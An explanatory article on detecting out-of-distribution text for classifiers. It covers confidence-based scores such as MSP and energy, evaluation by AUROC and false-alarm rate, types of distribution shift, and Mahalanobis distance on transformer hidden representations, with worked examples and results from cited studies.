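# Detecting out-of-distribution text with a classifier's hidden representations and confidence scores

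## What an outlier detector for a text classifier has to decide

A text classifier assigns writing to a fixed set of labels, such as positive or negative for a review, or one of 150 kinds of request for a voice assistant. Once trained on labelled examples, it returns one of those labels for any text, even text unlike anything in its training data. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection flags such text. *In-distribution text* comes from the same source and classes as the training data, while *outlier text* comes from outside that distribution. For each text, the detector decides whether to accept the classifier's label.

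*Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) relates out-of-distribution detection to older problems, including novelty detection, which is the search for inputs that fit none of the training categories, often so that a system can learn from them later. The name "out-of-distribution detection" became established in 2017, after *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) proposed common tests and a simple method for images, text and speech.

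Developers of dialogue systems face the same problem when users make out-of-scope requests. Larson, Mahendran and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction*, collected 22,500 queries covering 150 supported intents (the actions a user may want), plus 1,200 queries that match none of them, such as "how are my sports teams doing". BERT, a pretrained language model, picked the right intent for 96% of the supported queries, but a threshold on its probability caught only 52% of the out-of-scope ones. The dataset, now called CLINC150, was still among the test sets when Ganesh, Dozier and Seals (2026) compared 41 language models in *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification*.

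### From a film review to a label

A viewer might say of a film, "I hate this so much!" Hugging Face's *Behind the pipeline*, a page in the software company's course on language models, runs that sentence through a sentiment classifier and prints the numbers at each stage. The classifier is DistilBERT, a small transformer (the neural-network design behind most current language models). Its developers pretrained it on general text, then fine-tuned it (trained it further) on SST-2, a dataset of labelled sentences from film reviews.

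A tokenizer cuts the sentence into tokens, here five words and an exclamation mark, and replaces each with an integer. It also adds a marker at each end, which makes eight integers. The encoder, the part of the model that turns text into vectors, assigns a vector to each integer and passes all eight vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer mixes information between positions, so the vector for "this" comes to depend on "hate". A layer's output vectors are its hidden representations, and in this model each contains 768 numbers. Classifiers of this type usually use the vector at the opening marker to represent the whole text.

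A small final component, the head, maps that vector to one raw score per label, called a logit. Here the logits are 4.17 for negative and −3.35 for positive. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum. Since *e* to the 4.17 is about 65 and *e* to the −3.35 is about 0.035, the probabilities are 0.9995 for negative and 0.0005 for positive. The program returns the label with the larger probability.

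The same classifier might also receive a text about a motorcycle: "The chain on my old bike needs adjusting every few hundred miles, so I carry a spare link under the seat." Every stage runs as before. The tokenizer maps the words to integers, the encoder produces vectors of the usual size, and the head produces two logits. The two resulting probabilities must sum to one, so the larger is at least 0.5. Because the classifier has no third output, it labels the text positive or negative, though neither label is right.

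The training data doesn't help here because it contains no examples of "neither". *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings* (2022) describes the usual way to build a two-label sentiment dataset, which is to drop the neutral sentences and label those below the midpoint of the rating scale negative and those above it positive.

Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, ran a larger version of the motorcycle experiment. They gave SST-2 classifiers posts from 20 Newsgroups, a collection of online discussions on subjects including motorcycles, computer hardware and space. Older classifiers without pretraining often gave these posts a higher probability than film reviews. Pretrained transformers did better, but their probabilities for the two kinds of text still overlapped.

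### A score and a threshold

An outlier detector gives each text a score, which is higher the less the text looks like the training data, and flags any text that scores above a threshold. The score can come from the classifier's output, for instance by giving a higher score to texts with a lower maximum softmax probability (MSP), the probability of the predicted class. It can also come from the hidden representation, as a distance from the representations of the training texts. Many papers score familiarity instead and flag texts that fall below the threshold, which changes only the sign of the score.

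The builder can set the threshold without any outliers. *Is Fine-tuning Needed?* (Uppaal, Hu and Li, 2023) follows the convention of accepting about 95% of in-distribution text. With 1,000 film reviews kept out of training, the builder would score them all and set the threshold so that only the 50 highest scores exceed it. About one in twenty future reviews will then raise a false alarm, provided future reviews resemble those 1,000. This calculation can't predict how many outliers the detector will catch, because that depends on which ones turn up.

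*A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Detection in NLP* (Lang, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) argues that outliers collected in advance cannot cover every unseen case, because language allows endless combinations, and that a detector fitted to a small sample of them may generalise badly. Gathering even a small sample is laborious. When Larson and colleagues prompted crowd workers for out-of-scope queries, only about 69% of the queries they collected were out of scope.

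Some detectors do learn from example outliers. *SCOPE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a system for screening requests to large language models, uses example outliers to choose a layer and fit the score, but sets the threshold using only in-distribution text.

### Two measures of a detector

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a random outlier text gets a higher outlier score than a random in-distribution text. Calculating it doesn't require choosing a threshold. For example, suppose three in-distribution film reviews have outlier scores of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, and two outlier motorcycle posts have scores of 0.3 and 0.9. The post scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of one post and one review, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 83%. Guessing gives 50%, and a figure below 50% means the detector tends to score in-distribution texts as more outlying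 than outliers.

The false alarm rate at 95% recall (FAR95) depends on a threshold, which is lowered until the detector flags 95% of the outliers. Suppose the outliers are 100 motorcycle posts and the normal texts are 1,000 film reviews. If the threshold that flags 95 of the posts also flags 390 of the reviews, the rate is 39%.

Hendrycks and colleagues measured that rate for DistilBERT on the newsgroup posts, using MSP as the score. The AUROC for the same model and posts was 82%. Hendrycks and Gimpel would call this "good" on a rough scale, which they describe as debatable, but someone who had to review the flagged texts by hand might not consider it good.

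| SST-2 classifier, tested on 20 Newsgroups posts | AUROC | False alarm rate at 95% recall |
|---|---|---|
| Bag of words (word counts, no pretraining) | 17% | 100% |
| DistilBERT | 82% | 39% |
| RoBERTa (a larger pretrained transformer) | 90% | 22% |

Some papers reverse the second measure and report the share of outliers missed when 95% of in-distribution text passes. Neither measure reflects how rare outliers may be in real traffic.

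### Unfamiliar, unsure or wrong

People who want an outlier detector may be asking any of three questions, and the answers can differ for the same text.

An outlier detector has to decide whether a text is unfamiliar to the classifier. "The dumplings were superb and the waiter could not have been kinder" is unfamiliar to a film-review classifier because it comes from a different source than the reviews the classifier was trained on. The classifier can still correctly label it positive and assign that label a high probability.

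A classifier can be unsure about ordinary text, spreading its probability across the labels. For example, "Gorgeous to look at, and a chore to sit through" is an ordinary film review, and a nearly even split between positive and negative would be a sensible output. A detector that treats low confidence as a sign of outlier text will still flag it.

A classifier can mislabel text that is not an outlier. "I will treasure these two hours forever, mostly for the nap" is an ordinary film review, but a classifier that gives too much weight to "treasure" may call it positive with high confidence.

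The motorcycle paragraph is out-of-distribution, and both labels are wrong for it. The probability the classifier assigns to its chosen label depends on how the paragraph's particular words happen to affect the logits. If that probability is as high as it is for in-distribution text, the classifier makes a confident error, and a detector that uses only the probability will not flag the paragraph.

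Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) base their argument on this mismatch in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. A score based on the classifier's probabilities measures how uncertain it is between its existing labels, while a score based on hidden representations measures how far they lie from those of the training data. Neither measures whether the text comes from a different distribution, and training does not push a classifier to learn features that its labels do not require. Their demonstrations use images, but the argument applies to any kind of input. It implies that these scores cannot be guaranteed to detect outliers, although they may still work well on particular ones, as the RoBERTa figures above suggest.

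### When an outlier's label is still right

Whether a classifier mislabels an unfamiliar text depends largely on what has changed. In *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, Arora, Huang and He (2021) divide a text's features into semantic features, which bear on the correct label, and background features, which do not. *Semantic shift* is a change in semantic features, as when a flight-booking system receives a request for meal vouchers, a class it never had. *Background shift* is a change in topic, style or genre that leaves the correct label unaffected, as when a classifier for film reviews receives book reviews. Words such as "best" and "beautifully" appear in both kinds of review, but "book" replaces "movie". Other authors use "covariate shift" or "non-semantic shift" to mean much the same as background shift.

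When semantic shift takes the form of a new class, the classifier mislabels every text from that class because its label set does not include the correct label. A detector that catches all of these outliers therefore also catches all the classifier's errors on them.

Under background shift, a classifier can stay accurate on text that is easy to detect as out-of-distribution. Arora and colleagues trained RoBERTa on film-review sentences from SST-2 and tested it on Yelp reviews of restaurants and other businesses. It labelled 93.8% of the SST-2 sentences and 94.4% of the Yelp reviews correctly. A separate language model, which scored each text by how predictable its words were, distinguished the two sources with an AUROC of 98.7%.

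A perfect outlier detector in front of that classifier would reject every Yelp review, discarding 944 correct labels per 1,000 reviews to stop 56 errors. It would accept every film sentence, since those are in-distribution, and so let through all 62 errors per 1,000 sentences.

Background shift can also do more harm. In the same experiments, a classifier for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, was trained on one dataset (SNLI) and fell from 90.1% accuracy there to 67.5% on another (RTE). A slight change in the label set contributed to the gap. Flagging text is much easier to justify when the classifier mislabels about a third of it.

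Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, conclude that safety monitors should instead be judged by whether they reject the inputs that the model gets wrong. They also point out that the boundary of a distribution is hard to define. When they brightened test photographs in steps, an image classifier's accuracy fell from 93.7% to 80.4%, then 55.2%, then 37.9%, with no clear point at which the photographs became outliers. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) similarly criticizes papers that state the aim of catching wrong predictions but then measure the detection of distribution shift.

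This argument is persuasive when the only purpose is to stop wrong labels and the test texts have known correct labels. It fits other purposes less well. For example, the team behind a dialogue system may want to see unsupported requests because they show which features to build next.

### Near and far outliers

Outliers also differ in how closely they resemble the training data, though there is no agreed line between near and far outliers. *Detecting out-of-distribution text using topological features of transformer-based language models* (2023) uses HuffPost articles on politics and entertainment as in-distribution text. IMDB film reviews are far outliers because they plainly differ from those articles. News articles from CNN and the Daily Mail are near outliers. HuffPost's business articles are nearer still, since they have the same publisher and house style and differ only in subject.

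The distinction can greatly affect how well a detector performs. In their SCOPE tests, Li and colleagues applied one distance-based score to the hidden representations of Llama 2, an open language model. With film reviews as in-distribution text and sentences from a translation dataset as outliers, the AUROC was 99.9%. It was only 67.1% when they divided 77 types of banking request into 38 supported and 39 unsupported ones and used the same score to tell them apart.

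The motorcycle paragraph is a far outlier for a film-review classifier, and real users may seldom send text like it. Arora and colleagues leave such pairings out of their tests, reasoning that people usually know what a system is for. That is probably less true of an open chat box than of a review form. But testing a detector only on newsgroup posts doesn't show whether it can handle the banking problem.

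### What to do with flagged text

The simplest response is to abstain, which leaves the review unlabelled and excludes it from the statistics. When each case matters more, the system can pass the text to a person or ask the user for more information. A dialogue system can give a fallback reply that lists what it supports.

Larson and colleagues consider a missed out-of-scope request worse than a false alarm in that setting, because the missed request gets a completely wrong response, while a false alarm only makes the user rephrase. False alarms matter more if a reviewer has to spend ten minutes on every flag.

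Services built on large language models can also reroute requests. In the SCOPE example, a customer asks a shop's assistant for medical advice, but the assistant is meant to handle order tracking and returns. A detector that checks the request before the model starts generating text can send it elsewhere and avoid an unreliable answer. Lang and colleagues suggest a longer-term use for flagged text, in which human annotators label a portion of it and the system is trained on the new labels.

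For background shift, it may be better to keep the classifier's label. Hendrycks and colleagues want models to generalise to unfamiliar text where they can, and to abstain or fall back when the text belongs to no known class. If restaurant reviews begin to reach a film-review classifier, its operator could have people label a few hundred and compare their labels with the classifier's before deciding whether to block the rest.

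## Scoring text by the classifier's confidence

The outlier scores that need the least computation reuse the probabilities or logits that the classifier already computes when it picks a label. They need no example outliers or second model, and they add only a few arithmetic operations per text. The choice between probabilities and logits affects which outliers a score can separate from familiar text. Builders often can't compute logit-based scores for hosted models, which tend to return probabilities at most.

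### The formulas

A classifier with K labels produces a logit zₖ for each label k. Softmax gives that label the probability pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σ exp(zⱼ), where exp(z) means *e* to the power z and the sum runs over all K labels. The usual confidence scores are computed from these logits and probabilities.

| Score | Formula | Outlying when | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability (MSP) | largest pₖ | low | top probability |
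| Entropy | −Σ pₖ log pₖ | high | all K probabilities |
| MSP with temperature T | largest softmax probability after dividing every logit by T | low | all K probabilities, and usually labelled texts to fit T |
| Maximum logit | largest zₖ | low | logits |
| Energy | −log Σ exp(zₖ) | high | logits |

Entropy is zero when one label has all the probability, and it rises to log K when all K labels have equal probability. It can separate texts that have the same MSP. For example, the probabilities (0.5, 0.5, 0) have an entropy of 0.69, while (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) have 1.04. With only two labels, entropy and MSP rank texts identically, because the second probability is one minus the first. Hendrycks and Gimpel also tried a closely related score, the divergence of the probabilities from an even split, and got results similar to those of MSP.

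Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020) proposed the energy score in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*. The score has a temperature T, but larger values worsened detection in their image tests, so they set T to 1, which left no parameter to fit. The score uses the term log Σ exp(zₖ), called log-sum-exp, which behaves like a smoothed maximum of the logits. It exceeds the largest logit by at most log K, where K is the number of labels. This limit is 0.69 for a two-label sentiment classifier and about 5 for a classifier with 150 intents, so energy and maximum logit can differ noticeably only when there are many labels.

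Temperature scaling was first used to improve calibration, the match between a classifier's confidence and its accuracy. In a well-calibrated classifier, about 90% of the labels given with probability 0.9 are right. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) found that modern networks are often poorly calibrated, and recommended temperature scaling as the simplest and fastest remedy. The builder runs the classifier on labelled texts kept out of training, then picks the T that minimises cross-entropy, the average negative log-probability of the correct label.

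A temperature T above 1 makes the probabilities more even. Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, prove that raising T raises entropy, and that no other linear rescaling of the logits leaves every predicted label unchanged. They also point out that the method works without logits, because raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to sum to one gives the same answer. With a small calibration set, the classifier may get every text right. The best-fitting temperature is then zero, which makes the classifier fully confident in everything. Forbidding temperatures below 1 avoids this.

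Better calibration on in-distribution text, such as film reviews, doesn't imply better detection of out-of-distribution text, such as motorcycle posts. For a two-label classifier, scaling the logits by a single temperature can't change detection. The maximum softmax probability (MSP) depends only on the gap between the two logits, and dividing every gap by the same number keeps the texts in the same order, so AUROC and FAR95 don't change.

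With three or more labels, changing the temperature can change how MSP ranks inputs. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) introduced ODIN, which combines a temperature with small adjustments to the input. In one image test, it reduced the share of outliers missed from 34.7% to 4.3%. *Revisiting Energy-Based Model for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) reports that follow-up studies traced ODIN's success mainly to the temperature, which moves the softmax score back towards the logits. It moves the score only part of the way, because even at very high temperatures MSP ranks inputs by how far the top logit is above the average logit, which is still a difference between logits.

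### What softmax discards

Suppose a three-label classifier gives one text the logits (4, 0, 0) and another the logits (10, 6, 6). For the first text, exp(4) is 54.6 and the other two exponentials are 1 each, so the top probability is 54.6/56.6, or 0.965. For the second text, all three exponentials are about 403 times larger, but that factor cancels in the division, so the top probability is again 0.965.

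The two texts also match on every other score computed from the probabilities. Both have an entropy of 0.18, and both have an MSP of 0.79 at a temperature of 2. Their log-sum-exp values differ, at 4.04 and 10.04, because energy keeps the overall level of the logits, which softmax discards. An energy threshold can therefore flag the first text and accept the second, which no score based on the probabilities can do.

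The logarithm of MSP equals the maximum logit minus the log-sum-exp. For the first text that is 4 − 4.036 = −0.036, and *e* to the −0.036 is 0.965. Liu and colleagues argue that both terms tend to be higher for familiar inputs, so subtracting one from the other removes useful evidence. In their example, a familiar picture and an outlier have MSPs of 1.0 and 0.99 but log-sum-exp values of 11.19 and 7.11.

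The overall level of the logits helps detect outliers only if outliers have lower logits. Liu and colleagues argue that training lowers the energy of the training data, but the usual training loss depends only on the probabilities, so adding 6 to every logit leaves it unchanged. Any link between a text's familiarity and its logit level must therefore be indirect. Presumably the encoder learns features that raise the logit of the right label, and a text without those features gets low logits for every label. This is plausible for a cookery question sent to a classifier of computing topics, but less likely for a restaurant review sent to a film-review classifier, since "superb" will probably have much the same effect in both kinds of review.

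The level of the logits can also help when familiar texts fit several labels. A bank customer who asks where their new card is might fit both "card arrival" and "card delivery estimate". Each label may get a probability near 0.5, so an ordinary question looks out-of-distribution by MSP even though both logits are high. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2019) proposed the maximum logit in *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* because they saw image classifiers split their probability among similar-looking classes. It raised the average AUROC over MSP by only 0.14 points on CIFAR-10, which has ten fairly distinct classes, but from 76.0% to 85.8% on Places365, which has 365 kinds of scene.

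The choice of score matters least for a sentiment classifier with two classes, because its two logits often have opposite signs and similar sizes, like the 4.17 and −3.35 in the earlier film-review example. If they were exact opposites, MSP, maximum logit and energy would all rank texts identically.

Even with many classes, the best score can depend on the model. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adaptive Top-K Logits Integration* (2025) compared these three scores on three image classifiers, and each score came first on one of them. A builder who has the logits can compute and compare all three in the same run.

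### The baseline experiments on text

Hendrycks and Gimpel tested MSP on text before pretrained transformers existed. Their sentiment classifier averaged the vectors of a review's words and passed the result to a linear layer. They trained it on amateur film reviews from IMDB and used customer product reviews and short extracts from professional film reviews as outliers. The AUROC was 95% for the product reviews and 94% for the extracts.

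Topic classifiers gave more varied results. After training on 15 of the 20 Newsgroups topics, a simple classifier distinguished them from the other five with an AUROC of only 75%. On Reuters news stories, the AUROC was 92% with six topics in training and two held out, and 95% with 40 in training and 12 held out.

The probabilities were unreliable as literal estimates of how likely a label was to be right. In the smaller Reuters test, stories on the two unseen subjects got an average top probability of 72%, though none of the available labels was right for them. MSP still separated them well, because most familiar stories scored higher. The paper's case for MSP depends on this difference in ranking, so the experiments don't support flagging everything below a round number such as 0.7.

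The hardest test involved part-of-speech tagging, in which a model labels each word as a noun, verb and so on. A tagger trained on the *Wall Street Journal* gave words from weblogs an average top probability of 93%. The AUROC was 61% for weblogs and 80% for tweets. Hendrycks and Gimpel note that the weblogs were unusually close to newspaper prose. Weblogs also use the same parts of speech as newspapers, so the tagger's high confidence on them may often have been justified.

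### Film-review classifiers and five kinds of outlier

The earlier figures for newsgroup posts come from a larger set of MSP tests in the 2020 study by Hendrycks and colleagues. They gave the same SST-2 classifiers four more sets of outliers:

- Multi30K, English captions for photographs
- RTE and SNLI, the natural language inference datasets, with each pair of sentences joined into one text
- WMT16, the English side of an English–German translation dataset

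| Model | 20 Newsgroups | Multi30K | RTE | SNLI | WMT16 | Mean FAR95 | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 100% | 61% | 100% | 81% | 100% | 88% | 54% |
| LSTM with word2vec | 94% | 92% | 93% | 92% | 90% | 92% | 49% |
| ConvNet with GloVe | 71% | 63% | 56% | 63% | 63% | 63% | 73% |
| DistilBERT | 39% | 37% | 43% | 38% | 56% | 43% | 83% |
| BERT Base | 35% | 22% | 32% | 28% | 48% | 33% | 88.1% |
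| BERT Large | 29% | 23% | 29% | 28% | 44% | 31% | 88.4% |
| RoBERTa | 22% | 61% | 36% | 29% | 65% | 43% | 88.7% |

The columns for individual outlier sets give FAR95, so lower is better. Word2vec and GloVe are collections of ready-made word vectors. LSTMs and ConvNets are older kinds of network that read such vectors in sequence. Four more models without pretrained encoders had mean false alarm rates between 67% and 86%.

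The transformers' advantage was large, but the study doesn't establish what caused it. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that the variety of the pretraining text and the pretraining task may both contribute. The amount of text alone doesn't explain the advantage, since BERT's pretraining used roughly 3 billion tokens and GloVe's used about 840 billion.

RoBERTa has the best mean AUROC in the table, but its mean false alarm rate (FAR95) is ten points higher than BERT Base's. The two measures can rank models differently because AUROC averages over all pairs of texts, while FAR95 depends on the few outliers that are hardest to detect.

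Suppose two detectors are each tested on 1,000 film reviews and 100 outliers. Detector A scores 90 of the outliers above every review, but the other ten above only 400 reviews. Its AUROC is 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.4, or 94%. But to catch 95 outliers, it needs a threshold low enough to include those last ten, which also flags 600 reviews, so its FAR95 is 60%. Detector B scores every outlier above 900 reviews and below the other 100. Its AUROC is lower, at 90%, but its FAR95 is 10%.

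RoBERTa resembled detector A on the photograph captions. Its AUROC was close to BERT Base's (89% against 93%), but its false alarm rate was much higher (61% against 22%). RoBERTa's rate means that about one caption in twenty got a higher top probability than 61% of the film reviews did. Its narrow lead in mean AUROC came largely from the newsgroup posts, where it scored 90% and BERT Base 83%. BERT Base would have been the better choice for a system that must catch nearly all outliers, unless its users expected mostly newsgroup posts.

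### Newer scores on text

The 2020 study used only MSP. Baran, Baran and colleagues (2023) compared MSP with energy and several later scores in *Classical Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Benchmark in Text Classification Tasks*. They used the smaller version of RoBERTa and trained each classifier five times from different random starts. Their average AUROCs show where energy helped.

| In-distribution text | Outlier text | MSP | Energy |
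|---|---|---|---|
| News headlines, seven subjects | Headlines on ten other subjects | 74.2% | 77.6% |
| News headlines, seven subjects | Tweets | 74.8% | 84.8% |
| News headlines, seven subjects | SST-2 film-review sentences | 84.2% | 92.6% |
| Newsgroup posts on computers | Newsgroup posts on politics | 91.5% | 96.3% |
| IMDB film reviews | Yelp reviews | 76.0% | 74.9% |
| SST-2 film-review sentences | Yelp reviews | 75.7% | 75.0% |

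Baran and colleagues tested six pairings of newsgroup topics, and energy beat MSP in all of them, by 1.2 to 5.1 points. In six pairings of review datasets, energy always scored lower than MSP, but by at most 1.1 points, which is within the variation between training runs. Two-label classifiers produce logits that nearly mirror each other, which would explain why the two scores barely differ on the review pairings. These pairings are also cases of background shift, so a score that reflects confidence in the label is unlikely to flag them.

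The other confidence scores in the benchmark gave no consistent improvement on energy:

- ReAct cuts off unusually large activations before they reach the classification head. In the tests with news headlines it came within 0.3 points of energy.
- GradNorm measures the size of the gradient at the classification layer, which costs an extra calculation for each text. It beat MSP when the topic changed, but managed only 61.3% with SST-2 as training data and Yelp reviews as outliers.
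- KL-matching compares a text's probabilities with the average probabilities for each class, which the builder first has to collect from in-distribution data. It did worse than MSP in every test.

The benchmark also included nonsense headlines, which Baran and colleagues made by drawing words at random from the real headlines in each category and keeping the original lengths. When the words came from the seven training subjects, the AUROC was 59% for MSP and 60% for energy. Confidence scores are therefore poor at filtering out garbled text that uses familiar vocabulary.

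In a 2025 critique of outlier scores, Li and colleagues report a worse result for BART, another pretrained transformer. They trained it on Multi-NLI, an inference dataset covering several genres, and applied MSP, entropy, maximum logit and energy. With thresholds set to accept 95% of in-distribution text, all four scores also accepted the large majority of outliers. Switching between these scores can't fix the problem when a classifier produces similar logits for familiar and unfamiliar text.

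### Confidence from large language models

A large language model can classify text from a prompt that lists the labels, without a trained classification head, but the builder then has to extract a confidence score from its output. *Uncertainty-Aware Calibrated Clinical Text Classification with Large Language Models* (2025) describes two methods. In the first, the prompt numbers the possible diagnoses, the model is prompted to answer with the number alone, and the probability of that one token is the confidence score. In the second, the model is prompted to write its three best guesses with a percentage for each.

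Labels that span several tokens are harder to score. Ganesh and colleagues let their models generate label names freely and used the log-probability of the generated text as the confidence score. With longer label names, the models more often wrote something that wasn't on the list of labels. The calibration analysis was therefore restricted to MASSIVE, a voice-assistant dataset with 60 intents, most of which have names of one or two words. Further training to follow instructions improved calibration in some models and worsened it in others.

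In *Towards Universal Calibration for In-Context Classification*, Dhar, Sarawagi and Agarwal (2026) instead make the probabilities of the labels sum to one. They arrange the label names in a tree of tokens, so that "card_arrived" and "card_declined" share a branch until they diverge, and run the model at each fork to get the probabilities. This takes several runs per text and requires token probabilities, which commercial services expose only in part. Sampling the label many times and counting the answers can replace those probabilities, but it is expensive.

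The usual energy score can't be computed from even a complete set of log-probabilities, because each is a logit with the log-sum-exp already subtracted, which removes the logits' overall level. The total probability of the permitted labels can still be informative. If "positive" has probability 0.28 and "negative" has 0.02, the other 0.70 belongs to tokens that aren't labels. Rescaling the two to 0.93 and 0.07 hides how little probability the labels received. A developer could record the total as a possible warning sign, although a badly worded prompt would also lower it.

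Dhar and colleagues measured the average gap between confidence and accuracy when the prompt included randomly chosen labelled examples. The gap was 25.7 percentage points for Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, and 12.2 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Fitting a temperature to the examples in the prompt reduced it to 9.1 points for Phi-4-mini and, with the better of two fitting methods, to 6.7 for Gemini. Using a small separate network trained to predict whether the model's answer is right reduced it to 7.2 and 4.5, respectively. The test texts all belonged to the tasks in the prompts, so these tests covered wrong answers on familiar text but not outliers.

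Li and colleagues tested outlier detection in their SCOPE experiments, using Llama 2 without further training. MSP had an AUROC of about 64% for separating film reviews from translation sentences, 80% for newsgroup posts from inference sentences, and between 89% and 91% in two tests on CLINC150. For supported versus unsupported banking requests, it scored 47%, slightly worse than guessing. Energy was no more dependable, scoring 56% on the film reviews and 42% on the banking requests. The banking figure matches that of a score based on hidden representations to four decimal places, so one of the two may be a copying error. Distance-based scores did far better on the film reviews but had trouble with intents.

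A language model can also explicitly answer "out of scope." *Efficient Out-of-Scope Detection in Dialogue Systems via Uncertainty-Driven LLM Routing* (2025) pairs a language model with a small classifier to save money. The classifier handles each request first. If its uncertainty exceeds a threshold, the language model receives the request and the classifier's most likely intents, then picks one of them or answers that none fits.

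The language model learns to do this without any real outliers. The developers add a second copy of each training request, leave the correct intent out of its list of candidates, and label it "out of scope". The method's weakness is that an outlier the small classifier labels with high confidence never reaches the language model.

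## Scoring text by distance between hidden representations

A confidence score depends only on the logits. In the DistilBERT film-review classifier, the head reduces 768 numbers to two, and any sign of unfamiliarity that doesn't affect those two is lost. Distance scores use the 768 numbers directly, comparing a text's hidden representation with those of the training texts. A text that lies far from them gets a high outlier score. The builder needs access to the hidden representations, which hosted classifiers rarely return, but can use those from a separate open encoder instead.

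### The Mahalanobis procedure

Mahalanobis distance is distance from a mean, measured in units of the data's spread in each direction. To turn it into an outlier score, the builder takes five steps:

1. Run every training text through the encoder and save one vector z for each. The usual choice is the vector that the head receives, though another layer may work better.
2. Average the vectors of each class c to get its class mean, μ_c.
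3. Subtract from each vector the mean of its own class, and compute one covariance matrix from all the differences: S = (1/N) Σ (z − μ_c)(z − μ_c)ᵀ, where the sum runs over the N training texts. The diagonal of S holds the variance of each number in the vector, and the other entries record how pairs of numbers vary together.
4. Regularise S, for instance by adding a small positive amount to its diagonal, and invert it. Without the added amount, directions in which the training vectors hardly vary can dominate the result or make inversion impossible.
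5. For a new text with vector z, compute (z − μ_c)ᵀ S⁻¹ (z − μ_c) for every class. The smallest of these squared distances is the outlier score.

All classes share one covariance matrix because estimating a separate one for each class would take far more data. CLINC150 has about 100 training texts per intent, which is too few to estimate a 768 × 768 matrix, but a shared matrix can be estimated from all 15,000 texts.

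Suppose that vectors have only two numbers and that a class has mean (0, 0), variances of 4 and 0.25, and no correlation. The point (4, 0) has a squared Mahalanobis distance of 4²/4 = 4 from the mean. The point (0, 2) is nearer in ordinary distance, but its squared Mahalanobis distance is 2²/0.25 = 16. The class's standard deviations are 2 and 0.5, so (4, 0) is two standard deviations from the mean and (0, 2) is four. A detector with a threshold of 9 on the squared distance would accept (4, 0) and flag (0, 2).

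Mahalanobis distance also accounts for correlations. If both numbers have mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.9, the points (1, 1) and (1, −1) are equally far from the mean in ordinary distance, but their squared Mahalanobis distances are about 1.05 and 20. The second point is farther because familiar texts rarely have one number high and the other low.

### What the distance keeps and softmax cancels

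Suppose the first example also has a second class, with mean (6, 0) and the same variances. The point (0, 2) has a squared distance of 36/4 + 16 = 25 from the new class, so its score is still 16. If both classes form Gaussian (bell-shaped) clouds of equal size, the log-odds in favour of the first class are half the difference between the two squared distances. For (0, 2) that is (25 − 16)/2 = 4.5, which gives the first class a probability of 0.989.

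A text exactly at the first mean, (0, 0), has squared distances of 0 and 9. The difference is again 9, so the probability is still 0.989. Moving from (0, 0) to (0, 2) adds 16 to both squared distances, and softmax cancels any term shared by all classes. MSP therefore gives the same score to the most typical text possible and to one four standard deviations away, while their Mahalanobis scores are 0 and 16.

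Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018) introduced the score for image classifiers in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, motivated by the same mathematics. If the features of each class follow a Gaussian distribution and all classes share a covariance, the class probabilities have exactly the form that a softmax head computes. Lee and colleagues inferred that the features of a trained softmax classifier might be distributed this way. The inference is weak because many other feature distributions give the same probabilities, so the case for the method depends on its results.

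In one test, with the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images, the detector caught 90.9% of outliers and ODIN caught 45.6%. That version of the detector also adjusted each input slightly and combined the scores of several layers. On another pair of image datasets, the plain distance had an AUROC of 93.9%, better than MSP's 89.9% but worse than ODIN's 96.7%, and these two additions raised it to 99.1%. The input adjustment doesn't carry over directly to text, because a token can't change by a small amount.

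### Intent classifiers and their geometry

In *Revisiting Mahalanobis Distance for Transformer-Based Out-of-Domain Detection*, Podolskiy, Lipin and colleagues (2021) applied the plain version of Mahalanobis distance to intent classification. They fine-tuned RoBERTa on three datasets, scored the same models with MSP and with Mahalanobis distance, and averaged the results over ten runs. The datasets were CLINC150; ROSTD, whose outliers are mostly subjective, vague or over-emotional requests; and SNIPS, which has seven intents, some of which they held out of training to serve as outliers.

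| In-distribution text | AUROC, MSP | AUROC, Mahalanobis | FAR95, MSP | FAR95, Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLINC150 | 97.1% | 98.4% | 11.6% | 6.8% |
| ROSTD | 99.3% | 99.8% | 2.2% | 0.5% |
| SNIPS | 95.3% | 97.6% | 25.5% | 12.3% |

The gains in AUROC look small because MSP already performed well, but the false alarm rate fell by at least 40% on every dataset. The SNIPS figures varied widely with the choice of held-out intents. A convolutional network with GloVe word vectors gave less consistent results. Mahalanobis distance scored about a point higher than MSP on CLINC150 but lower on SNIPS (87.1% against 93.7%), so how well the distance score works depends on the quality of the representation.

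Podolskiy and colleagues attribute RoBERTa's results to how fine-tuning arranges the vectors. On CLINC150, the class means are almost equal in length and nearly at right angles, with an average cosine similarity of 0, compared with 0.35 in the convolutional network. Each text's vector points in nearly the same direction as its class mean. The familiar texts therefore lie close to a subspace of the 768-dimensional space with about 150 dimensions, one per class.

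Familiar texts vary very little in the remaining 600 or so directions. Outliers often extend into those directions, and dividing by a tiny variance turns a small displacement into a large distance. Ordinary Euclidean distance, which weights every direction equally, did much worse. Neither RoBERTa before fine-tuning nor the convolutional network showed this pattern.

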